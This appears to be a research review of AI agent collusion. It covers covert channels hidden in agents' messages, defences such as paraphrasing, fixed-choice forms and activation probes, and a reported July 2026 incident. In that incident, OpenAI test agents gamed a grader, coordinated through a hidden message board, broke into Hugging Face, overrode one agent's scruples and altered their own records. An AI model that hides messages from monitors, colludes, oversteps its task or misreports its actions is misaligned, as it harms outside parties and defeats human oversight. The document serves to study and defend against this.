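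One agent worked for a security company and knew which of four network connections was malicious, but had to keep this confidential. It wrote short updates about a public report unrelated to the answer. A second agent, working for a customer, read each update and chose a connection to block. Both learned whether the choice was right, and the first agent also saw which connection the second had chosen. They played 60 rounds, with a new malicious connection drawn at random each time. A monitor compared every update with the public report and blocked anything that looked like a disclosure or a code.

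The second agent and the monitor always ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the results at the end of ten games for each sender. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a blocked update counts as a failure.

| Sender | Updates delivered | Correct connection blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
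| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The agents had developed the code from experience. When the researchers gave Sol's final updates to a receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds, it was right only 26.2% of the time. When they replaced an update with one written for a different connection, the experienced receiver chose that other connection in all 160 tests. With memory of only the latest eight rounds, the receiver was right 95.6% of the time.

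The monitor saw one update at a time and had no such experience. It also missed some things it might have caught, such as the 42 of Sol's 160 final updates that described the logs as under review or investigation, which the public report didn't support. But when Dineen and colleagues excluded updates from Sol and Terra that contained such unsupported additions or recognizable codes, the receiver still identified the connection in 220 of 228 cases with its history, compared with 63 without it.

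The experiment doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary work. The score rewarded the agents for passing on the fact they had to keep secret, and they had many chances to practice. Claude Opus 5 developed a working channel in only three of ten games, and the monitor blocked most of Sonnet 5's final updates. The channel was also slow, since a choice among four connections carries only two bits.

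Deliberate training can produce a larger channel. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) found that training models only to hide messages substantially damaged their other abilities. Adding ordinary training data largely repaired the damage in models trained with a lightweight method, without removing the channel. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), models learned to hide 32-bit secrets, and their average scores on standard tests fell by only 0.8% to 6.4%. A developer therefore can't rely on poor performance to reveal a hidden channel. The researchers used activation probes to look for these models.

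### Rewriting messages between agents

An active warden can try to destroy a hidden message by rewording the letter that carries it. Wartime censors did this with telegrams. Anderson and Petitcolas retell the story of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

In a multi-agent application, a separate model can paraphrase every message before delivering it. This breaks an assumption behind perfectly secure hiding, that the text arrives unaltered. When Dineen and colleagues paraphrased the final updates from the ten Sol games, the receiver's success rate fell from 98.8% to 45%, which is still well above guessing.

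Paraphrasing worked less well when the agents could adapt to it. In three new games, the researchers paraphrased every update, starting in the first round. The agents learned more slowly, but the receiver finished with 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% correct, compared with 100% in three matching games without paraphrasing. A defense may therefore look stronger than it is if a developer tests it only on a code the agents have already developed.

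How much of a hidden message survives paraphrasing depends on where the sender hides it. Anwar and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write loan summaries that secretly signaled whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to use that signal to predict the loan decision. In this artificial task, nationality determined every decision. They tested six ways of hiding the signal, two per table row, against two paraphrasers. The figures show how often the model still predicted the decision correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

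| Where the signal was | No paraphrasing | Light paraphrasing | Aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Choice of words and sentence structure | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Choice or interpretation of facts | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

A faithful paraphrase keeps a message's meaning, so it also keeps any signal in that meaning. If a research subagent signals something by mentioning a software library's license before its speed, or by describing the same fact as a strength or a weakness, rewording the sentences may not remove the signal.

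Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the messages. A language model compared samples and judged that the aggressive paraphraser had changed important content in 16% of summaries and the light one in 3%. In one case, the aggressive paraphraser changed annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same number, which made them 12 times as high. When it paraphrased summaries with nothing hidden in them, another model correctly predicted 59% of loan rejections, down from 67%, partly because the paraphraser dropped exact figures and other bad news. Dineen and colleagues' paraphraser caused similar damage. In 45 of 160 cases, it changed the stated status of logs from available or awaiting review to already under review.

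A paraphraser can also learn to expose a signal. Anwar and colleagues studied a simple coin-flip task in which a model used code words in its reasoning. They trained a paraphraser to make that reasoning as useful to a model that didn't know the code as to one that did. With the paraphrased reasoning, the former performed almost as well as the latter, without making the latter worse. However, training the paraphraser required a model that already understood the code.

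Paraphrasing is also hard to use as a test for hidden content. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 by training some copies of an earlier model on Opus 4.6's original reasoning and others on paraphrases of it. If both groups learn equally well, the reasoning may contain no useful hidden code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the group trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or just damaged the reasoning.

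### Forms with a few fixed choices

A developer can instead require agents to write in a restricted format. Each message can then carry at most log₂(*N*) bits, where *N* is the number of different messages the format allows.

Suppose the research subagent in the invoice example can return only a form with three fields:

- one of eight approved libraries
- a confidence level of low, medium or high
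- whether a person should check the choice, yes or no

There are 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 possible forms, so each carries at most about 5.6 bits, including its honest content. If the facts clearly favor one library, a dishonest subagent that still recommends it can vary only the other two fields. These have six combinations, or about 2.6 bits. By comparison, a four-sentence answer with 20 places where either of two wordings would do can carry 20 bits, enough for more than a million different messages.

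A form like this makes it slow to leak large secrets. Sending a 128-bit access key at 2.6 bits per form would take 50 forms. But agents may need few bits to coordinate. In the example of teams sharing a computer, agreeing on one of the 15,504 possible sets of five nights takes about 13.9 bits, or six forms. A developer therefore needs to limit the number of messages as well as their format, and make sure the agents have no other channel.

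Dineen and colleagues tested a format in which the sender could only choose one of four prepared sentences. All four summarized the same public report, and their order changed every time. Each choice could carry two bits, exactly enough for a secret with four possible values. After 24 rounds, pairs of Sol agents communicated the secret correctly 95% of the time. No monitor screened the sentences, but one that checked them against the report would have found nothing wrong.

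A longer list of possible sentences lets each sentence carry more information. In a separate test that allowed signaling, two Sol agents had to match 64 sentences about the weather, time of day and elevation with 64 values. They agreed 87.5% of the time before exchanging any messages to work out a code, because both could recognize a natural order in the sentences.

The simplest improvement is to remove choices that make no difference to the task. If four sentences mean the same thing, the application can offer the agent just one of them, so the wording carries zero bits. Likewise, a program can set the confidence level by a fixed rule instead of letting the agent choose it. The agent could still signal by giving a dishonest answer or delaying a message, but a screen can at least check whether an answer is wrong.

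Dineen and colleagues didn't measure how much a restricted format hurts useful work. It could hurt a lot if the next agent needs details that don't fit the format, much as the summaries used for isolation left out details that ORBIT's coding agents needed.

### Comparing behavior with and without the message

A hidden message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose looking at decisions instead of text. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each does the same task with and without the message:

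steganographic gap = receiver's improvement from the message − sentinel's improvement from the message

An honest, clearly written message should help the receiver and the sentinel about equally, so the gap between their improvements should be close to zero. If only the receiver improves, the message contains something the sentinel can't use.

The controls in the confidentiality experiment come close to this test. The experienced receiver was right 98.8% of the time with Sol's updates and 27.5% of the time with a standard reply, a difference of 71 points. The same model without the history was right 26.2% of the time with the updates, barely better than guessing. The gap between the two receivers is therefore about 70 points. The monitor had approved every update.

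In the loan experiment, the test found gaps of 27 to 52 percentage points for all six ways of hiding the signal, including the two that survived paraphrasing. One of the largest gaps was inflated because the sentinel had trouble with an unfamiliar style of summary. When the sentinel first rewrote the summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%, which would shrink that gap from 52 points to about 35.

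A gap can appear without any secret code, simply because the sentinel is weaker or less familiar with the material. Harmless shorthand between two agents that have worked together for months may also produce one. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with strong sentinels is better evidence of hidden content.

The test also depends on choosing the right task. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve math problems, so the gap for that task was close to zero. But it could no longer tell whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, and the gap for that question was large. A developer who doesn't know what agents might be hiding could easily choose the wrong task.

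The test works only if the developer can replay the message, observe the receiver's decision without letting it cause real harm, and see the effect before the test ends. It would not catch a message that tells an agent to do something next month. The test also requires running two models repeatedly, with and without the message, so it is better suited to checking samples or investigating an incident than to screening every handoff.

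### Communication that isn't in words

All of these defenses except the last assume that agents communicate in text. That is mostly true today, but *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), an AISI report based on interviews with 25 experts, warns that it may change. Future systems might store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers taken from a model's internal state. One agent could then pass its internal state to another without turning it into text.

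If agents exchanged vectors instead of text, a text screen couldn't read their messages, even if the agents were hiding nothing. Vectors can also carry much more information than a form allows. For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 65,536 bits, although a model may not be able to use all of them.

Paraphrasing doesn't apply to a message sent as a vector, and a developer can't easily check whether a changed vector still means the same thing. The steganographic gap would also be hard to interpret. A sentinel built on a different model probably couldn't use the vector at all, so the gap would be large whether or not the agents were colluding. A sentinel built on the same model might understand the vector but might also share the agents' aims. Activation probes are a possible alternative because they already read internal states.

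UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes a disagreement among experts over whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. If they do, developers would lose one of their best sources of evidence about what a model is doing. Developers could still require agents to write their handoffs in words, but those words might leave out much of what the agents had considered.

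## Detecting collusion from a model's internal activity

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before it produces the next word. An agent secretly rigging a decision might write the same sentence as an honest agent but have different activations. An activation probe looks for such differences, so it could in principle detect collusion even when every message looks harmless.

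Probes scored almost perfectly in the first tests of detecting collusion. Later tests showed that the probes had mostly detected which agents had been told to collude, whether or not those agents did.

### How a probe scores a group of agents

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions. Four agents discuss a choice, such as which of two patients should receive a liver, and then vote. In half the runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option, and they agree on a strategy in a private chat before the discussion. The 50 cases come from 17 fields, including medicine, law and hiring, and form the core of a set of tests called NARCBench.

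To train a probe, the researchers record each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, in several layers near the middle of the model. They rescale each number so that it averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. They then label every agent as a colluder or honest and fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups. A new agent's score is

score = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

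where *z* is the agent's rescaled activations and *d* is the weights. If a model had only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, an agent with activations of 2 and −1 would score 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. One layer of Qwen3-32B has 5,120.

A probe scores one agent at a time, so a monitor still has to combine the scores. Suppose four agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.3 and −0.1. A method called Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.2. Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, giving 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores. Two other methods train another classifier on the whole group. Rose and colleagues doubt that any method is best in every case, because the right choice depends on how many agents collude and how much each one stands out.

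*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called AcMAS. It averages the activations of agents doing normal work and flags any agent whose activations point too far from that average. It needs examples of attacks only to set the threshold for flagging.

### From committees to blackjack

The best methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committee cases from fields the probes hadn't seen, with all four models Rose and colleagues tested. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to two new kinds of task, blackjack and a set of six team jobs such as reviewing code or recommending stocks. In blackjack, one agent counts cards and uses coded table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two invent the code before each game, and it sounds like ordinary conversation. The table gives the average AUROC of the five methods.

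| Model | Blackjack | Team jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on blackjack, but the best method wasn't the same for every model. With GPT-OSS, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. With Qwen, Activation Alignment scored 1.00 on blackjack but 0.48 on the team jobs. A developer has to choose a method before knowing what the agents will do, and could easily choose one that detects their collusion poorly.

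On the team jobs with Llama, the best method had a high AUROC but caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false-positive rate. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. Peak Suspicion's AUROC on the team jobs fell from 0.84 when two of four Qwen agents colluded to 0.51 when two of eight did.

Language models that read the blackjack table talk did poorly unless they were shown what to look for. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) highlights that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones, when asked only to watch for anything suspicious. After seeing examples of similar card counting, it identified all 20 colluding games with no false alarms, so the text contained enough evidence. When the examples came from the committee cases instead, which are closer to what the probes had learned from, it caught 11 of 20. The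 probes' advantage was that they needed no examples of card counting.

However, they may have had an easier clue, because only the colluding players' instructions described them as members of a secret card-counting team.

### Agents that refused to collude

A model's activations depend on everything it has read, including its instructions. Rose and colleagues gave all four committee members an identical final prompt, but the colluders had already read their secret instructions. The same problem can affect probes for single models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common way to train deception probes, in which the model's answer stays the same and only the instructions change from honest to dishonest.

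Mohsin and Rahman noticed that every colluder in the published tests had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. They reran the committee cases using Qwen3-14B and added agents that received the same secret instructions plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. These agents refused in the private chat and almost never voted for the colluders' option, so a collusion detector should treat them as honest.

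A probe trained by NARCBench's method could not tell colluders from refusers. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents that had a private chat for an honest reason, but only 19% of agents with no extra instructions.

The researchers then trained a better probe by including refusers and other innocent agents among the honest examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, and at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 86% of collusion attempts. But the refusers' instructions contained an extra sentence, which the probe could have detected. To check, they deleted the secret instructions and private messages and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three repeat tests, to 0.75 on a code-review task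 and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models.

Deleting the instructions gives the probe text unlike anything in its training, which could account for some of the drop. Another comparison avoids this problem by using runs in which the agents had instructions to collude but made no private deal and didn't vote for the intended option. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of runs where the agents acted on the instructions and 5% of runs with refusers. A live version of the alarm usually went off in the same round that the secret instructions arrived.

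Colluders were very easy to distinguish from ordinary honest agents. A classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the group did so with an AUROC of 0.88. It scored 0.54 when distinguishing colluders from refusers, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Scoring after the vote

The timing of a test can also inflate its results. Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful if every colluder voted for the intended option. A rule that flagged any group where someone had voted for that option reached an AUROC of 0.990 without examining a model. The rule found nothing before the vote, and language models that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when tested before the vote.

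Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench scores its committee cases after the vote as well. The revised NARCBench paper is unclear about this, because one passage describes taking activations from the three rounds of discussion and another describes taking them from the final recommendation.

### When agents choose for themselves

To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical secret instructions and told them that following them was entirely their choice. Most colluded, but 560 refused. A probe trained to distinguish the two groups can't rely on the presence of the instructions, because both groups received them.

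On new cases, this probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. Much of that performance may come from the private chat, where agents announce what they have decided. With the instructions and private messages deleted, its AUROC was 0.73, better than the other probe's 0.61. At 0.73, a random refuser would score above a random colluder about 27% of the time. After the deletion, the two groups differ only in what they wrote in public, so the 0.73 must come from traces of the decision in that text, not from a hidden thought that the text leaves out.

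At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe first caught only 19% of collusion attempts. Adding more kinds of innocent agents to its training raised this to 45%, with the instructions and private chat back in place. If 10 of 10,000 discussions involved collusion, the probe would then catch 4 or 5 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would catch 2 or 3 and raise about 10 false alarms.

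The detector's worst errors were on agents that coordinated honestly, probably because it had learned to detect private agreement more than intent to deceive. Training it on more joiners didn't help.

Probes have also done poorly on collusion that nobody requested. Rose and colleagues used a setup from Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) in which two agents must approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault keeps them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. The best of the five methods detected this with an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues concede that some of these approvals may have been poor judgment rather than collusion.

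Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on episodes released by Shi and colleagues, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. But in Rose and colleagues' runs, agents stated such reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Whether a text monitor is enough may therefore depend on the model and the setup.

### A goal trained into the weights

In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into the model instead of giving it in secret instructions. They trained one version of Qwen on replies from agents that had colluded, after deleting the instructions that prompted those replies, and a second version on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. They then gave every agent the same honest instructions. In a pilot, agents running on the first version voted for the option the evidence didn't support 96% of the time, while those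 running on the second never did.

The probe that had mostly detected instructions told the two versions apart with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices reached 0.928. Two classifiers that read only the public messages reached 0.76 and 0.81. The first probe still scored 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the option in public.

This shows that the first probe can respond to something other than instructions, but not that it detects a decision. Mohsin and Rahman interpret such probes as mostly detecting a collusive goal that the agent holds and hasn't refused. Some evidence supports this. When the researchers erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction didn't reduce it. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't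 make them collude.

The probe may instead be detecting a writing style. The first version of the model learned from colluders' replies, so it may have picked up their style as well as their goals. The second version controls for the general effects of extra training, but not for the effect of learning that style. The test also covered only 10 committee cases and one trained version of the colluding model.

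Neither probe worked well as an alarm at the threshold set on earlier data. The first flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups with the honest version and 28% of groups with the original model. The second raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of groups with the trained-in goal.

Work on single models provides better evidence that probes can detect things text monitors can't. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both gave the same denial of having a particular goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. No text monitor could have told the lies from the honest denials, because the text was identical.

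That probe looks for statements a model believes are false, which is narrower than looking for collusion, because an agent can help rig a vote without saying anything it believes is false. Mohsin and Rahman also cite work by Haralambiev (2026) in which a model trained to believe in its harmful goal could evade such probes.

### How much the public messages reveal

The better of Mohsin and Rahman's probes caught 86% of attempts before the vote, far more than any monitor that read the discussion. To see how much evidence the discussion contained, they had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round.

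At a 1% false-positive rate, this classifier caught 5% of attempts. In the 57% of attempts where no colluder argued for the intended option in public, the classifier caught none and the probe caught 77%. The probe did better largely because it can detect the secret instructions, which the classifier is not given. A probe would not be needed to find those instructions if the monitor could read them directly.

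The 5% limit applies to judging agents by the positions they take, and other features of the text can reveal more. A simple word-based classifier caught 20% of attempts, and a Mistral model reading the discussion caught 25%. On the code-review task, the classifier based on positions caught 36%. The silent attempts also mostly failed and made up only 19% of the successful ones, so a text monitor has more evidence to use in the cases that do the most damage.

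### What a fair test needs

Mohsin and Rahman turn their checks into a procedure for testing any collusion detector, including one that reads text:

- Score every attempt, including failed ones, before the outcome is known.
- Include agents that receive the instruction to collude and refuse it.
- Delete the instruction and test again.
- Compare agents that had the same prompt but made different choices.
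- Include a case where the goal comes from training and no prompt mentions it.
- Find out how well a classifier does with only message lengths and speaking order, and how well one does with only public positions.

The test also needs enough honest runs to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. NARCBench's team jobs include at most 36 honest runs for each model. A detector that raises no false alarms in 36 honest runs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest runs with no false alarms.

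A threshold may not carry over to a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe from committees to code review, its AUROC was still 0.994, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5%. Moving from code review to committees produced 4.0%. A developer can fix this by resetting the threshold on honest runs of the new task, which doesn't require any examples of collusion.

Agents may also behave differently if they know about the probe. In one test, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when agents knew that a monitor was reading their internal state, and to 55% when colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss. Nobody in these studies trained agents to beat the probe, which would be a harder test.

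### Who can look inside the agents

A probe needs the activations of every agent it monitors. A company that runs open-weight models on its own computers can access them, and so can a developer such as OpenAI for its own models. The small firm in the invoice example probably can't, because it would rent its agents from a provider that supplies only text. It would have to rely on the provider to run the probes.

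A probe that detects instructions can still be useful to these operators. If a web page hijacks the research subagent, or someone tampers with a model's training, the operator may not know that a harmful instruction or goal exists. A probe might reveal it before the agent does anything suspicious. Such a detection would be a reason to investigate the agent, but not proof that it had colluded.

Agents from different companies are much harder to monitor this way. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing platform where competing suppliers' agents secretly agree on who will win each contract. The platform's operator can see the bids, their timing and perhaps some tool calls, but not the internal activity of any supplier's model. Ghanem proposes a detector that uses only what the operator can see, but has so far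 published only placeholder results for it.

The suppliers' model providers could each run a probe and share the scores. They would have to trust one another's results, and the scores might not be comparable. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and AcMAS needs a separate baseline for each.

Another option is to run transcripts from one company's model through a different model whose activations are available. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, to look for agents that had falsified something. A probe on GLM's activations reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57% of cases at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 19% at 1%. Since GLM receives only the transcript, this method can't detect anything in Gemini's activations that left no trace in the text.

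## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

A monitor works only on the agents and channels a developer connects it to. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these agents.

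Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, pieced together what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as their report, in a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

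### Stuck agents and a shared store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

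OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own isolated computer without internet access. But they could all install software from the same package store, a program called Artifactory, and create folders there with names long enough to hold a short message.

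On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used a folder name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

This wasn't the first such board. The table combines dates from OpenAI's two accounts.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note in the store asking others for a missing file | No alert reported |
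| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store, partly with information from the notes | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the store | A security tool flagged network scanning. Staff traced it to the test and the board, and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashed the store | Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the store, which also erased the board |
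| 8 July | Agents started a new board and got back onto the internet | No alert reported |
| 10–13 July | Agents found Hugging Face passwords online, shared them and broke into its systems | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | A security tool flagged unusual account activity |

OpenAI found the July board through an alert, more than ten days after the first message was posted there. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, partly because the passwords they had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

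### What the messages were for

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages with simple text patterns. Of the messages that weren't files, about 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked a question or made a request, 10% reported results, and 5% coordinated who should act and when. The rest were automatic logs. Agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files.

At first, the agents mostly helped each other with their tasks. By 10 July, most messages were about fooling the test's grader. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they looked for information about the grader, and some thought Hugging Face might have it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined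 the attack in its busiest hour, an AI reviewer judged that 97 were interested in the grader and 21 wanted to help other agents.

The work had a loose hierarchy. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer split the search for a way around the grader among hundreds of agents, who often passed parts of their work to others. While active, the newcomer sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it.

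Other agents looked for those with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath" before going ahead.

The agents also made rules. An agent could post a hold to stop others from touching something, or a veto to block a plan, and some shared files had an owner. The rules worked well in one case where an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none answered. Agents also overwrote each other's work and posted under each other's names by mistake, and at least 19 of them began to sign messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single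 agent could have, but they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's servers but stopped, reasoning that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. No person had given authorization, and a screen that compared the message with the original task could have caught this.

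The agents occasionally restrained each other. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a computer the agents had broken into. Another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. A few agents read the board and refused to take part. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none told one.

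### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI was already monitoring many of its agents. In March 2026, as Tarre reported, it described a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking read internal coding agents' sessions after they ended. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The company also monitored the reasoning of many of its models in training. But OpenAI writes that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do.

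The agents with the most hacking ability and the fewest restrictions had the least monitoring. The 99.9% coverage figure was a share of coding traffic that didn't include these agents.

Extending the March system to ExploitGym might not have prevented the attack either. That system read each session only after it ended, and the agents that led the attack were still running when they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Most of them stopped early the next morning, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

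The agents set off the three security alerts by scanning a network, overloading a server and using accounts in unusual ways. None of the alerts came from a system that read the messages. People saw the board in late May and again on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided in June that the test could continue. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. A better detector alone wouldn't have been enough, because somebody also had to recognize that agents talking to each other was a reason to stop the test.

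OpenAI has since made several changes:

- It requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next major model, the rule also covers everyday use with tools.
- It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
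- It is writing rules for escalating misbehavior, which will list unauthorized coordination between agents as a possible trigger.
- It removed Artifactory from the computers its research agents use, and it is training models to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.

In late August, OpenAI wrote that some research work was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work still needed further upgrades.

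### Screening the channel or the agent

The agents mostly didn't hide what they were writing. They used clipped English in capital letters, with words such as "HELP", "ASK" and "URGENT", so a screen wouldn't have needed methods for finding concealed text. Single messages were often hard to follow without context, and most of the files were compressed, but the investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 they identified.

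False alarms wouldn't have been much of a problem either. A sample suggested that, in the part of the store that held the board, over 90% of the other entries were related to cheating and less than 5% came from ordinary use. Harmful messages are usually rare. Even a crude screen could have raised the alarm if it had been reading folder names in the package store.

But there was no reason to put a screen on the store. Developers normally put screens at handoffs between agents, and each of these agents was working alone. A developer trying to list every place where OpenAI's agents could send a message would have found none. Even a list that included the store would have been incomplete, because the same agents also left messages in other parts of the store, passed files through an outside service and used datasets on Hugging Face. When OpenAI erased the first board, agents built another within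 days.

The alternative is to monitor the agent. Posting a message is an action, so it appears in the agent's own record whichever channel the agent uses. The record also includes the agent's reasoning, which was unusually frank in this case. Many of the OpenAI agents wrote that they were cheating or that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, whereas ORBIT's colluding agents made changes that looked harmless one at a time.

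OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also ran its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before a coding agent takes them, on some of the agents' records. OpenAI reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a case that OpenAI already understood. It reviewed past runs with monitors that it had tuned, with hindsight, to find this kind of behavior. Neither account gives a false-positive rate or the number of records tested. "More than a day before" could also mean an alert early on 10 July, after agents had already taken over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

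This kind of monitoring also depends on models continuing to reason openly. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). If a model's reasoning reveals less, the monitor would have to rely more on the model's actions.

### An investigation that relied on the same model

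The investigators later had to screen the same messages. They had about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for anyone to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of subagents. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages, which was also more than the investigators could check properly.

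Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Its habit of adopting an agent's point of view also distorted its summaries. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. An early search for deception missed that agents had altered small parts of their own records. A later search found such changes in about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI writes that none it observed reached the logs its monitors read.

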